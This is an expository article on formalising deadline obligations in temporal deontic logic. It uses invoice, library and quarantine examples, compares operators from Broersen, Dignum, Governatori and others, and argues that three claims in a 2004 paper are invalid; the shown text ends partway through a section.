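# Obligations with deadlines in temporal deontic logic

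## What a deadline obligation is and the logics used to write it

A deadline obligation is a duty to do something by a certain time or event, such as returning a library book within three weeks or finishing work before dinner. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and temporal logic deals with what is true at different moments. Logicians and computer scientists have combined the two to write deadline obligations since the 1990s, largely because they want software that can plan around contracts and regulations or detect when somebody has broken one. A common notation is O(p ≤ d), where p is the state to achieve and d is the deadline. It means that p must become true no later than d does.

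*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) starts from the commercial rule that customers must pay within 30 days of receiving the invoice. A formal version of this rule has to represent four facts.

1. The duty starts when the invoice arrives. Before that the customer owes nothing.
2. A single payment, on any day up to the thirtieth, fulfils the duty and ends it. If the customer pays on day 20, then from day 21 there is nothing left to do.
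3. Non-payment turns into a breach at a definite moment. An unpaid invoice on day 12 is perfectly in order; Governatori and colleagues date the violation to day 31.
4. After the breach the customer still owes the money, and perhaps a fine on top.

The fourth fact does not follow from the other three. A baker who fails to deliver a wedding cake by the time of the party breaks a very similar duty, but that duty lapses because nobody wants the cake the next morning.

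The deadline need not be a date, either. Someone who must finish work before dinner may not know when dinner will be. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, gives the Dutch traffic rule that a driver must indicate direction before turning off, where d is the turn. So most of the logics treat d as a condition that becomes true at some moment, and for the invoice d is "the thirtieth day is here". Dignum, Broersen and colleagues make this choice deliberately in *Meeting the Deadline*, and acknowledge that writing "within one week after delivery" directly requires a richer language that can refer to times explicitly.

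### Two ways to write "ought"

The usual starting point for the deontic half is standard deontic logic (SDL), a modal version of a system that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. A model of SDL has a set of states and a relation R that links each state s to its ideal alternatives, the states in which everything is as it should be from the standpoint of s. Then O p is true at s when p is true in all of them:

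M, s ⊨ O p if and only if M, t ⊨ p for every t with R(s, t).

Every state must have at least one ideal alternative. Talk of ideal worlds is customary, but it "is not innocent", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum give the axioms in *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*. If an implication and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent, O(p → q) → (O p → O q); no contradiction is obligatory, ¬O⊥; and every theorem is obligatory.

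It follows that O p and O ¬p cannot both hold at s. If they did, p and ¬p would both be true in every ideal alternative to s, which is impossible because at least one such alternative exists. This principle is called axiom D.

SDL cannot distinguish an unpaid invoice that is not yet due from one that is overdue, because it does not represent time. The natural way to express a breach in SDL is O p ∧ ¬p, meaning that the customer ought to pay and has not. This formula is already true on day 12, when the customer has done nothing wrong.

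A second difficulty concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone violates another obligation. A late fee is one example. Meyer and colleagues give an example from software: there should be no error; if there is an error, there should be a warning; if there is no error, there should be no warning; and there is an error. These four statements seem consistent, but their natural translations into SDL, O ¬e, e → O w, O(¬e → ¬w) and e, are not. The first and third yield O ¬w, the second and fourth yield O w, and axiom D forbids the pair. Meyer and colleagues examine a dozen "paradoxes" of deontic logic and argue that all but this kind are harmless for specifying computer systems. Paradoxes of this kind are important for deadlines because contracts contain many clauses about what a party owes after being late.

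Alan Ross Anderson took another route in the 1950s. He kept the ordinary logic of necessity and added one special proposition for the bad outcome. As Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, reports the idea, an action is obligatory when omitting it entails a sanction, and forbidden when committing it does. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-Andersonian) Attitude*, states it as a formula. With □ for "necessarily", and with Viol as the name of the special proposition, it becomes:

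O p ↔ □(¬p → Viol).

Stig Kanger also developed such a reduction, and a typescript of it was circulating in 1950, according to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*. The main entry credits Ernst Mally with the first use of deontic constants, though without the reduction. The constant can stand for something other than a punishment: Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, glosses it as "the violation" or "the bad thing" in a later version where Anderson replaced the ordinary "if … then" with a stricter one.

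In both approaches, O p means that p is true in every ideal state. If we call a possible state ideal when Viol is false there, this is what □(¬p → Viol) means, since it is equivalent by contraposition to □(¬Viol → p). Axiom D, which excludes conflicting duties, becomes the assumption that Viol is false in some possible state. If O p and O ¬p both held, Viol would be true whether or not p was, so every possible state would be in violation.

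Anderson gives deadline logicians a proposition, Viol, that they can attach to a moment. Viol is a formula like any other, so it can be false on day 12 and true on day 31, and other rules can refer to it. In SDL, by contrast, the relation R determines which states are bad, and R is outside the language. Dignum and colleagues introduce one constant Viol(a) for each agent a, true at the moments when a violates a deadline. Meyer and colleagues do something similar for a library. If a borrower keeps a book for more than three weeks, a violation atom becomes true, and a second rule attaches a $2 fine to that atom.

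They also explain why a system designer would want to include violations in the model. It is a hard constraint that a person's age never decreases, so a database that records a decrease is wrong. The rule that borrowers return books within three weeks is a soft constraint. Borrowers sometimes keep books longer, and the database has to record this as a violation.

### Time as a line and time as a tree

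Four states are enough to show how the temporal part of the logic works. Let p be true at the moment of payment and d be true on the thirtieth day. The example starts on the twenty-ninth day, with the invoice still unpaid.

| State | Day | True there | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 29 | neither p nor d | s1 or s2 |
| s1 | 30 | p and d | nothing further |
| s2 | 30 | d | s3 |
| s3 | 31 | p | nothing further |

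In one course of events the customer pays on the last day (s0, s1), and in the other the customer misses the deadline and pays a day late (s0, s2, s3).

Linear temporal logic (LTL) evaluates formulas along one course at a time. X p ("next") is true when p holds at the next moment, F p ("eventually") when p holds now or at some later moment, and G p ("always") when p holds now and at every later moment. At s0, X p is true on the first course and false on the second. F p is true on both, including the one where payment is late.

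The remaining operator is "until", and here the papers differ. Broersen sets out three versions side by side: one ignores both the present moment and the end point, one counts the present but not the end point, and one counts both. From here on, φ U ψ has the following meaning, with the present counted and the end point left out:

φ U ψ is true at moment i if ψ is true at some moment j ≥ i, and φ is true at every moment k with i ≤ k < j.

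This is how Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, treat the end point too, and Dignum and colleagues also leave it out of their basic operator. Nobody loses anything by the choice, since one can always write the version with the end point as φ U (φ ∧ ψ). (Broersen's middle version has a further quirk: ψ must come strictly later than the present.)

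Whether "until" (U) counts its end point decides whether payment on the last day is in time. "Payment no later than the deadline" becomes ¬d U p, meaning that the deadline does not arrive until payment does. On the first course, p becomes true at s1 and d is false at s0, so the formula is true if the end point is not counted. If it is counted, d must also be false at s1. But d is true there, so the same payment would be late. On the second course, the formula is false under either convention, because d becomes true at s2 before any payment.

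The order of the two arguments matters just as much. Governatori and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write "p should occur before d" as an obligation of the form p U d. Under the convention above, p U d would instead require p to be true at *every* moment until the deadline.

Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the whole tree. It puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, where A means "on every course from here" and E means "on at least one". At s0, E(¬d U p) is true because the customer can still pay in time, and A(¬d U p) is false because the customer might not do so. AF p is true because payment comes sooner or later on both courses. AX d is also true, because tomorrow is the thirtieth day whatever the customer does. Logicians call such a fact settled.

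Nothing in the tree so far makes s2 worse than s1, because CTL describes what can happen without ranking the branches. Making Viol true at s2 marks it as worse. The CTL definitions of O(p ≤ d) are essentially conditions on where Viol has to be true.

### Duties to achieve and duties to maintain

The invoice rule is an achievement obligation, which requires the customer to make something true at least once before the deadline. Another rule from Governatori and colleagues, that customers must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account, is a maintenance obligation, because p has to be true at every moment until the period ends. A customer can breach the account rule on any day of that period, but breaches the invoice rule only by failing to pay by day 30. Most prohibitions are maintenance obligations, since a duty to avoid some bad state is a duty to keep its negation true.

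Broersen, who calls the end of the period a relief condition, shows that one can define the second kind of duty through the first. A duty to maintain φ until ψ is the obligation O(ψ ≤ ¬φ). In the account example, the thirtieth day must arrive no later than the first moment without a positive balance. A customer can comply with O(p ≤ d) in two ways, by bringing about p before d or by holding off d for as long as p has not come about. The account holder cannot make the thirtieth day come sooner, so complies in the second way, by keeping the balance positive until that day.

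The translation is compact, but it does not capture violations that continue after the first. Suppose the balance is below zero from day 20 to day 30. Broersen's definition attaches the penalty only to the first failure, on day 20, while the rules of Governatori and colleagues yield a violation on each of the eleven days. Soldà and colleagues also keep the duty in force after its first violation, and they consider this an advantage of their system. The difference matters to a bank that charges by the day, but not to one that blocks the account at the first breach.

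Soldà and colleagues add punctual obligations, which an agent must fulfil as soon as something triggers them. Their example of pandemic rules includes all three kinds. A person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until a negative test (maintenance). A person already in quarantine when testing positive must also report being in quarantine before the negative test (achievement). Anyone breaking quarantine must not, at that moment, report being in it (punctual).

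### A short history

The early work was meant for software agents, programs that keep an agenda and have to decide what to do next. Governatori and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Dignum, Weigand and Verharen for this motivation. Dignum and Kuiper's *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (1997) joined temporal logic to a deontic logic of actions, so that a designer could require an action immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline or periodically. Their *Specifying deadlines with continuous time using deontic and temporal logic* then took up continuous time. At Utrecht the emphasis moved from actions to states and branching time. Broersen, Dignum and two colleagues used CTL in *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines* (2004) and again in *Meeting the Deadline*, where they borrowed an operator for "the agent sees to it that" from the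 STIT logics of agency. Broersen's 2006 paper replaced CTL with alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which can express what an agent has a strategy to bring about. In 2007 Governatori and colleagues objected that existing work had mostly left out what happens after the deadline, and they responded with a typology in defeasible logic, a rule-based logic in which one rule can override another. Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider's *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* put deadlines into timed intervals and added a "reparation" operator for contrary-to-duty cases. In 2025 Soldà and colleagues objected that much of this literature offers no clear path to implementation, and they turned to answer set programming, a form of logic programming that already has efficient solvers.

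## Why "eventually p before d" does not state an obligation

Linear temporal logic can express the invoice rule's condition, "p no later than d", as ¬d U p, without any deontic operator. This formula always correctly determines whether a completed course of events met the condition. But people need the rule while the month is still running, and most of all when somebody has failed to pay.

### Sorting courses of events

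In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) doubted that LTL could represent legal norms and illustrated the problem with a short, invented privacy act modelled on Australian legislation. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but someone who has collected it illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it. The act also forbids collecting medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information without accessing it. The defence covers the personal information, but the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them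 agreed.

In his LTL version, the company breaks no rule. He wrote "A is forbidden" as G ¬A and "A is permitted" as F A, since deontic logicians usually define permission as the absence of a duty to the contrary, and ¬G ¬A is equivalent to F A. With A for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, "if A is forbidden, so is D" became G ¬A → G ¬D. The company did collect personal information, so G ¬A is false and the conditional is true.

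Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the translation was to blame, because "permitted" does not mean "will happen". They described the illegal courses directly instead. With C for a court order and B for destroying the information, a course violates the act if

F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B))).

The formula means that at some moment without a court order, the company collects medical information, or it collects personal information that it never destroys. A second formula describes the courses with no illegal collection, and a third describes those on which the company makes up for illegal collection by destroying the information. Every possible course satisfies exactly one of the three formulas, and the company's course satisfies the one for violations.

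Alechina and colleagues seem right about this, and Governatori had already conceded much of it. He wrote that his example refutes only one LTL formalisation, and that one could always collect the acceptable courses and derive the norms from them. He thinks this is useless because people must first do the legal reasoning themselves, deciding which norms are in force when and which courses violate them. Alechina and colleagues' reply does not really answer that objection. The words "compliant" and "violating" appear in the English text next to the formulas, and nothing in the formulas themselves distinguishes a description of illegal courses from a description of courses on which it rains.

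The same goes for ¬d U p. If a customer pays a €100 invoice on day 20 and a donor gives €100 to a charity that day, the formula is true in both cases, although the donor owed nothing. It is also true if the customer's brother pays the invoice. The formula also doesn't record a breach. In the four-state example above, the customer who misses the deadline pays at s3, on day 31. The formula is false at s0 on this course, but it is true at s3, because p is true there and the truth of an "until" formula depends only on the present and the future. Its truth value on day 31 is therefore the same as if the customer had never been late, so a rule about late fees cannot use it to identify the late payment.

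In *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013) put the missing information into the model separately. They write a norm as a triple (c, p, t), where c is the trigger and t is the time allowed. Under (buyer has paid, buyer has receipt, 1), the seller owes a receipt within one day of the payment. The norm is a stable part of the agents' environment, and a payment creates a particular obligation under it. Each state has one label for the obligations in force and another for the violations that have occurred. Before the buyer pays, the seller has no obligation and no violation, and with half a day left to provide the receipt, the seller has an obligation but no violation.

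### The formula as a hard constraint

A designer could also impose the formula on a system. Requiring A(¬d U p) at s0 deletes the branch through s2 and s3, and leaves a model in which every customer pays on time. Sometimes a designer wants this, as with a ticket barrier that opens only for passengers with a ticket, unlike an inspector who fines passengers. Broersen points out that the result is no longer a norm. His obligation operator takes the bad consequence of failing as an extra argument. If that argument is ⊥, which is never true, the agent has no way to reach d without p.

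If the customer pays late, the constraint ¬d U p contradicts the facts. According to Governatori, a very important difference between norms and other constraints is that an agent can violate a norm without creating an inconsistency. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasons from ¬d U p and a record of the late payment could derive both that the customer owes a fee and that the customer owes none.

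### Why putting O in front is not enough

Suppose we keep the failing courses in the model and put O in front of a temporal formula. *A Dynamic Approach to Temporal Normative Logic* (Ju and Grilletti 2017) defines a suitable O on trees in which some states are bad. A course is legal if no later state on it is bad, and O φ is true when φ is true on every legal course from the current state. The simplest way to write an achievement obligation is then O F p, "p ought to come about some day".

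Broersen argues that nobody can violate an achievement obligation that has no deadline. In his example, a smoker who has a duty to stop can answer every challenge by saying that he will stop later, and nothing that has happened up to then refutes him. Broersen expects most deontic logicians to agree that an obligation nobody can violate is not an obligation. He concludes that an achievement obligation needs a deadline, which is a condition that produces a violation if p has not come about first. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk make the same argument about a seller who owes a receipt with no time limit.

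The argument can also be stated in terms of bad states. If O F p is true, every course on which p never comes about must contain a bad state. That state occurs at a definite moment, which is effectively a deadline. Without such a state, postponing p forever is legal and O F p is false.

Many everyday duties have no stated deadline, and Broersen accepts that these must have an implicit one. His example comes from a puzzle that Chisholm published in 1963, which includes the sentence that a man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours. Broersen adds a condition "too late", which becomes true after exactly n steps, and claims that the sentence makes no sense as an achievement obligation without it. This is a strong claim, since the sentence doesn't mention time, and he admits that nobody can read the value of n from it. Still, a man who plans to help in forty years has surely misunderstood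 the obligation.

### Liveness and safety

The smoking argument illustrates a distinction that computer scientists draw between safety and liveness requirements on a running program. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (2023) explains that if a course of events fails a *safety* requirement, some finite beginning of it already proves the failure, whereas no finite beginning can prove that a *liveness* requirement has failed. "The balance never drops below zero" is a safety requirement. F p is a liveness requirement because p can still come next, whatever has happened so far.

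One part of the violation formula for the privacy act has the same weakness. Under it, a company that collected personal information illegally is in violation if it *never* destroys the information, so one that has kept it for ten years can still comply by destroying it later. Alechina and colleagues note in passing that in real life there would be a time limit.

Adding d changes this. If the thirtieth day passes without payment, the events up to then prove that ¬d U p is false and show when the failure occurred. But d may never arrive. On a course with neither p nor d, ¬d U p is false because "until" requires p to come eventually, yet no finite part of the course proves it. A pure safety requirement needs "weak until", W, where φ W ψ is true if φ U ψ is true or φ stays true forever. The formula ¬d W p is false only on courses where d arrives before p, and the arrival of d proves it false.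 The stronger formula, ¬d U p, is equivalent to (¬d W p) ∧ F p, so it combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement.

Whether a deadline obligation should contain ¬d W p or ¬d U p depends on how one treats deadlines that never come. Dignum and colleagues list three answers for the extreme case O(p ≤ ⊥), where the deadline condition is a contradiction. One can deny that such a duty exists, accept it as a void duty that nobody can violate, or hold that the agent must still comply some day. If d is ⊥, then ¬d W p is true on every course, which matches the void duty, whereas ¬d U p reduces to F p, which brings back the problem in the smoker example. Their formula for the third answer, O(p ≤ ⊥) → AF p, is also odd because it turns the duty into a prediction that p will happen on every course once the agent has the duty.

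A calendar date avoids the difficulty, provided that time progresses. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that "something good will happen eventually" is a classical liveness requirement, while "something good will happen within a certain amount of time" has many characteristics of safety. He explained this by defining safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. Without this condition, a model could place its states at half a day, three quarters of a day, seven eighths of a day and so on, and go through infinitely many of them without ever reaching day 30. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such models by requiring that, for every time t, each course eventually has a state later than t.

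Ju and Grilletti prove a related result about commands. When an agent is commanded to make φ true, he checks the states he could reach, one by one, and marks a state as bad if no legal course through it makes φ true. Suppose the command is to make F p true, where p means that the table is clean, and that every day he can clean the table or leave it. From each state with a dirty table he could still clean it the next day, so he marks no state as bad. The course on which the table stays dirty forever therefore remains legal, and the command does not produce the obligation O F p.

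Their theorem concerns contents φ that do not mention bad states. Setting aside commands that the agent has no legal way to carry out, which he ignores, commanding φ always produces the obligation O φ exactly when any failure of φ shows after finitely many steps. "Make p true within two steps" passes this test. So does "keep p true forever", although a failure may take any finite number of steps to show. Of the formulas above, ¬d W p passes the test and ¬d U p does not.

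For Ju and Grilletti, a command without a deadline can still have meaning. From an external perspective, they write, the agent should clean the table, though on whichever day he wants. Their logic instead follows the agent's own perspective, from which he has no obligation because there will be no point in time at which he has violated it.

### Burning the library book

Broersen considers cases in which people do seem to violate an achievement obligation that has no deadline. A borrower who must return a book some day can burn it, and someone who must shake hands with the president some day can cut off his own hands. In both cases the failure is certain after a finite time, because the agent has made p impossible.

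Broersen accepts these objections as valid and gives two replies. First, some possibilities are beyond the agent's control. A smoker, for example, cannot make it impossible for himself to stop smoking. A man who dies a smoker has definitely failed to stop, but then his death serves as the deadline d. Second, the borrower's duty would require very little. If burning the book is the only way to violate it, a borrower who keeps the book on a shelf for the rest of his life has done nothing wrong. Broersen finds this a contrived reading of "return the book some day".

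Marking bad states gives the same result. After the command to return the book some day, every state in which the borrower has burned it without first returning it is bad, since no course through that state includes a return. The course on which the book stays on the shelf is legal, so the command forbids burning the book but does not require returning it. This suggests that the borrower who burns the book violates a different duty, to keep the return possible. That is a maintenance obligation, which needs no deadline because a single lapse proves the breach. Broersen proposes something like this. One can define obligation so that a duty to achieve p brings with it a duty to keep p possible, which makes the library case a violation but not the smoking case.

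Fairness requirements raise another problem, because a badly designed agent can violate them even though they have no deadline. A designer might specify that a software agent must distribute its deliberation fairly over its goals. If the code contains a loop that never gets to the third goal, the designer can prove the violation from the program, without waiting to observe an infinite run. Broersen replies that the agent has no decision to make about this, since it cannot choose another design (unless it can alter itself, which he allows). So his argument is about duties that are meant to guide an agent's choices. It does not show that a requirement needs a deadline when somebody else checks it by inspecting the agent.

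### When p becomes impossible before the deadline

The burned book is a problem even when there is a deadline. Suppose the book is due on day 21 and the borrower burns it on day 5. Before the fire, E(¬d U p) is true, because the borrower can still return the book in time. After the fire it is false, so failure is inevitable sixteen days before d. One can date the breach to day 5 or to day 21.

Dignum and colleagues raise the possibility that an obligation could be violated before its deadline d in models with continuous time. Actions in such models have a duration, so an agent can run out of time before d. For example, a borrower who lives two hours from the library is already too late one hour before it closes. The two definitions they give use discrete time, however, and the stricter one rules out any violation before d.

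Ju and Grilletti, on the other hand, are committed to the early date. A state becomes bad as soon as no legal course through it fulfils the command, even if the deadline has not arrived. Because only legal courses count, a customer who can now pay an invoice only by stealing the money is already in a bad state. Their models also simplify most real cases by treating every branching in the tree as a choice for the agent, so they do not distinguish a borrower who burns the book from one who loses it in a house fire.

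The early date lets the library order another copy on day 6. But using it requires knowing what is still possible, which people get wrong, while the late date requires only a calendar and a record of returns. Broersen notes in a footnote that if the borrower can reproduce exactly the same book, burning it apparently did not destroy the possibility of complying. A librarian who had recorded a breach on day 5 would then have to withdraw it when the borrower arrived with the copy on day 20.

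It is probably best to keep the two dates separate. If the borrower has a duty to return the book by day 21 and another duty to keep the return possible until then, the fire violates the second duty on day 5, and the first is not violated until the deadline passes. The library can respond to the violation on day 5 without treating the book as overdue. The drawback is that this adds an obligation the original rule did not mention.

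### Two times and three readings

An obligation is in force at one time and often concerns another. Broersen calls these its *validity time* and its *reference time*. On day 12 the customer has a duty to pay by day 30, so the validity time is day 12 and the reference time is the next eighteen days. Broersen cites Lindström and Rabinowicz, who drew the distinction for logics of time and knowledge, and he believes that failing to draw it causes a lot of confusion.

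A temporal operator inside O shifts the reference time, and one outside O shifts the validity time. O F p means that the customer now has a duty to pay some day. F O p means that the customer will some day have a duty to pay, which may be true of someone who has not yet ordered anything.

A deadline obligation can therefore have three different readings, depending on where the temporal operators go. The simplest reading is a duty now with temporal content:

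O(¬d U p).

On the day the invoice arrives, the customer has a duty to pay by the thirtieth day. The formula has the right reference time, but it concerns only the moment of evaluation. Whether the customer still has the duty on day 12 depends on the rest of the logic. In standard deontic logic, each state has its own ideal alternatives, so the duty on day 1 implies nothing about day 12. In the trees of Ju and Grilletti, the duty persists to day 12 if the customer has not yet paid or reached a bad state, because the legal courses from day 12 are the remainders of legal courses from day 1.

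Alternatively, one can read the deadline as the time until which the duty persists:

(O p) U d.

Now O p is true on every day before the thirtieth. This makes the validity time explicit, but the content of the duty no longer includes the deadline. If O p requires payment at once, the customer is in breach on day 12, which was the original problem with standard deontic logic. If it requires payment some day, nobody can violate it. The duty also continues after the customer has paid on day 20. Writing (O p) U (p ∨ d) repairs only the last of these defects.

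The remaining reading combines the two:

O(¬d U p) U (p ∨ d).

On every day until payment or the deadline, whichever comes first, the customer has a duty to pay by the deadline. This fits the invoice best. Broersen's 2006 operator, which is defined by when a violation occurs, has nearly the same property. If O(p ≤ d) is in force, the agent cannot prevent it from staying in force until p or d occurs, or forever if neither does. Allowing for the case where neither occurs is again the difference between W and U.

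Solutions to Chisholm's puzzle also differ over validity time. In the puzzle, a man ought to help his neighbours, and if he goes he ought to tell them that he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he does not go. It seems odd that he should have a duty to help and at the same time a duty not to say that he is coming. Broersen reports that Prakken and Sergot suggested that the duty to help could be in force until the man violates it, and the duty not to tell from then on. Broersen does not accept this solution, because a man deciding now what to do has to take account of duties in force now, including those he already knows he will violate.

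## Defining the obligation by when it is violated

In their 2004 paper, *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*, Broersen and colleagues do without a separate "ought" operator. They take a CTL tree, add Anderson's constant Viol, and define a deadline obligation by where Viol has to be true. An agent has a duty to achieve p by d if no possible course of events reaches d without p and without a violation:

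O(p ≤ d) := ¬E(¬p U (d ∧ ¬Viol)).

The "until" in this formula counts its end point. A course therefore goes wrong only if p is still false when d arrives, and payment on the last day is in time. With the "until" that leaves out the end point, the same definition becomes ¬E(¬p U (¬p ∧ d ∧ ¬Viol)). A third version is equivalent to both and easier to read:

A((d → Viol) W p).

On every course, until p comes about, any moment at which d is true is a moment of violation. The safety requirement discussed above, ¬d W p, excludes courses on which d arrives before p, but the new formula allows them as long as Viol is true when d arrives. If Viol is false everywhere, the definition reduces to A(¬d W p) and the duty is a hard constraint again.

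### The invoice, state by state

In the invoice tree above, the customer on day 29 (s0) either pays the next day (s1) or misses the deadline (s2) and pays a day late (s3). Suppose Viol is true only at s2.

| State | True there | O(p ≤ d) | O(p ≤ d) if Viol were false at s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | neither p nor d | true | false |
| s1 | p and d | true | true |
| s2 | d and Viol | true | false |
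| s3 | p | true | true |

There are two courses to check at s0. The first reaches d at s1, where p is also true. The second reaches d at s2 without p, but Viol is true there. The definition excludes neither course, so the customer has the duty on day 29. If Viol were not true at s2, the second course would reach the deadline with neither payment nor a violation, and the duty would disappear at both s0 and s2. The customer has the same options with or without the label Viol on s2, which is all that the duty adds to the tree.

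The rows for s1 and s3 look wrong. The formula is true at both whether or not s2 counts as a violation, so the definition gives the customer a duty at s3 to pay by the thirtieth day even in a tree where nobody ever owed anything. This is the definition's main flaw, though it also has some better properties.

### Properties that the definition gets right

The definition allows us to weaken what the agent must achieve:

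O((p ∧ q) ≤ d) → O(p ≤ d).

A tenant who must hand over the keys and the parking permit together by noon must hand over the keys by noon. For the same reason, O(p ≤ d) implies O((p ∨ q) ≤ d), which is a version of Ross's paradox. In the usual example, also given by Soldà and colleagues, someone who ought to send a letter ought to send it or burn it. The original duty remains, even though the derived one sounds like permission to burn the letter. An agent who burns it satisfies the derived duty but still violates the original one at the deadline.

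We can also strengthen the deadline condition:

O(p ≤ d) → O(p ≤ (d ∧ e)).

If the tenant must pay before the landlord visits, the tenant must pay before the landlord visits on a rainy day. This inference is valid because Viol must be true at *every* d-moment that comes before p, and each rainy visit is a visit. Broersen lists the inference as invalid for his 2006 operator, which requires a penalty only at the first d-moment. If the landlord visits first in sunshine and then in rain, and the tenant never pays, that operator requires a penalty at the sunny visit but not at the rainy one.

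Under this definition, O(p ≤ d) and O(q ≤ d) do not imply O((p ∧ q) ≤ d), although the corresponding inference is valid in standard deontic logic. Suppose that Anna has to be at the town hall at some time before Friday, and at the bank at some time before Friday. If she goes to the town hall on Wednesday and to the bank on Thursday, she violates neither duty. A duty to achieve p ∧ q by Friday, however, would require her to be in both places at once. The inference does hold if p and q stay true once achieved, as with "Anna has registered" and "Anna has opened an account", because both are then true from the later visit onward.

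Anna can even have O(p ≤ d) and O(¬p ≤ d) at the same time. For example, she may have to be in the office at some time this week and out of it at another, and she has already trivially fulfilled one of these duties. Axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out the corresponding pair, Op and O¬p.

Finally, the duty persists until p or d:

O(p ≤ d) → A(O(p ≤ d) W (p ∨ d)).

To prove this, suppose that p is false today and that a course starting tomorrow reaches d without p and without Viol. Adding today to the front of that course gives a bad course that starts today, so O(p ≤ d) would already be false.

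This proof does not assume that d is false today, so the definition gives more than the property above. The duty persists until p even if d comes first, as Dignum and colleagues note. This has an effect only for some choices of d. If d means "today is the thirtieth", it is never true after day 30, and the surviving duty cannot produce another violation. If d means "the thirtieth has come", it stays true, and Viol must be true every day until the customer pays.

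Under the 2004 definition, an obligation whose deadline has already arrived, O(p ≤ ⊤), implies that either p is true now or there is a violation now. Dignum and colleagues restate the definition for an agent a, replacing p with "a sees to it that p" and Viol with Viol(a). In their version, seeing to something takes one step, so an agent with an immediate deadline is in violation even if p is already true. They argue that an agent needs time to decide and act. This is reasonable for an agent who learns of the duty at the last moment, but less so for one who paid yesterday and is then told to pay by today.

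### Three claims that seem to be wrong

Broersen and colleagues leave the proofs of their properties to the reader. The properties above follow from the definition in a line or two. Three of the paper's other claims appear to be false. The arguments below against those claims are not from the paper, but they are short enough to check by hand.

One claim is that deadlines chain together:

O(p ≤ d) ∧ O(d ≤ e) → O(p ≤ e).

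Suppose that a company must have its accounts audited (p) before its annual meeting (d), and must hold the meeting by the end of June (e). It seems to follow that it must have its accounts audited by the end of June. Take a tree with a single course of three moments:

1. Nothing relevant is true.
2. The company holds its meeting without an audit, so d and Viol are true.
3. June ends, so e is true. Viol is false, and the company never has the audit.

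At the first moment, O(p ≤ d) is true because the only d-moment is a violation. O(d ≤ e) is true because the meeting took place before the end of June. But O(p ≤ e) is false because June ends with no audit and no violation. Broersen (2006) lists this chaining property as invalid for his later operator but gives no counterexample.

Chaining becomes valid if Viol stays true on every course once it has become true. Any course that reaches e without p then has Viol true at e. If the company has not held its meeting by then, O(d ≤ e) makes Viol true at e. If it has held the meeting, it did so without an audit, so O(p ≤ d) made Viol true at the meeting, and Viol is still true at e. Something like this condition may have been intended, but the definition does not contain it.

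The second claim is negative. Broersen and colleagues consider it a strength of their operator that it avoids "weak agglomeration" of deadlines, which they regard as counterintuitive:

O(p ≤ d) ∧ O(p ≤ e) → O(p ≤ (d ∨ e)).

This is valid under their definition. At any moment when d ∨ e is true and p has not yet come about, the first duty makes Viol true if d is true, and the second does if e is true. The converse also holds, because we can strengthen d ∨ e to either d or e, so the two sides are equivalent.

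It also does not seem counterintuitive. If a tenant must pay the deposit before getting the keys, and must pay it before the first of May, then the tenant must pay it before whichever comes first.

Weak agglomeration fails for Broersen's 2006 operator. Under that operator, an agent has a duty unless some strategy guarantees reaching the deadline without p and without the penalty. Suppose that either d or e will arrive tomorrow, that other people decide which, and that there will be no penalty. The agent has no strategy that guarantees d and none that guarantees e, so both O(p ≤ d) and O(p ≤ e) hold. But the agent can guarantee d ∨ e by waiting, so O(p ≤ (d ∨ e)) does not hold. The CTL operator is false if even one possible course of events reaches the deadline without p and without the penalty, so it cannot make the first two obligations true and the third false.

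The last claim is that nobody can have a duty to make a contradiction true immediately, ¬O(⊥ ≤ ⊤). Replacing p by ⊥ and d by ⊤ in the definition gives AG Viol, which means that there is a violation now and at every later moment on every branch. A tree in which Viol is true everywhere satisfies this formula, so O(⊥ ≤ ⊤) is possible. Excluding it requires the assumption that some reachable moment is free of violation, EF ¬Viol. The same assumption gives Anderson's reduction its axiom D.

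In his 2006 paper, Broersen correctly lists ¬O(⊥ ≤ ⊤) as invalid for an arbitrary penalty, but he still seems to make a related mistake. He lists as valid the claim that O(p ≤ ⊤) and O(¬p ≤ ⊤) never hold together under the same penalty. A few lines later, he correctly lists a principle by which a penalty already in force makes every O(p ≤ ⊤) true. Applying this principle to both p and ¬p makes both obligations true, which contradicts the earlier claim.

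These errors don't undermine the definition, and the middle one even means that the operator is better than claimed. But a designer who relied on chaining to combine two clauses of a contract would derive duties that the model does not support.

The third case also raises the more general question of how to treat impossible duties. Dignum and colleagues say that one can either rule out O(⊥ ≤ d), following standard deontic logic, or accept it and conclude that there will certainly be a violation when d arrives. Their simple definition accepts it, and so does the 2004 operator, for which O(⊥ ≤ d) is equivalent to AG(d → Viol). Under both definitions, an impossible duty is therefore just an unavoidable violation at d.

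### Doing something makes it a duty

Broersen and colleagues admit that their definition has an unwelcome consequence. If an agent achieves p before the deadline, it follows that the agent had a duty to do so. The simplest case is

p → O(p ≤ d),

which explains the odd rows for s1 and s3. If p is true now, no course starting now can avoid p, so none can be bad. More generally,

A(¬d W p) → O(p ≤ d).

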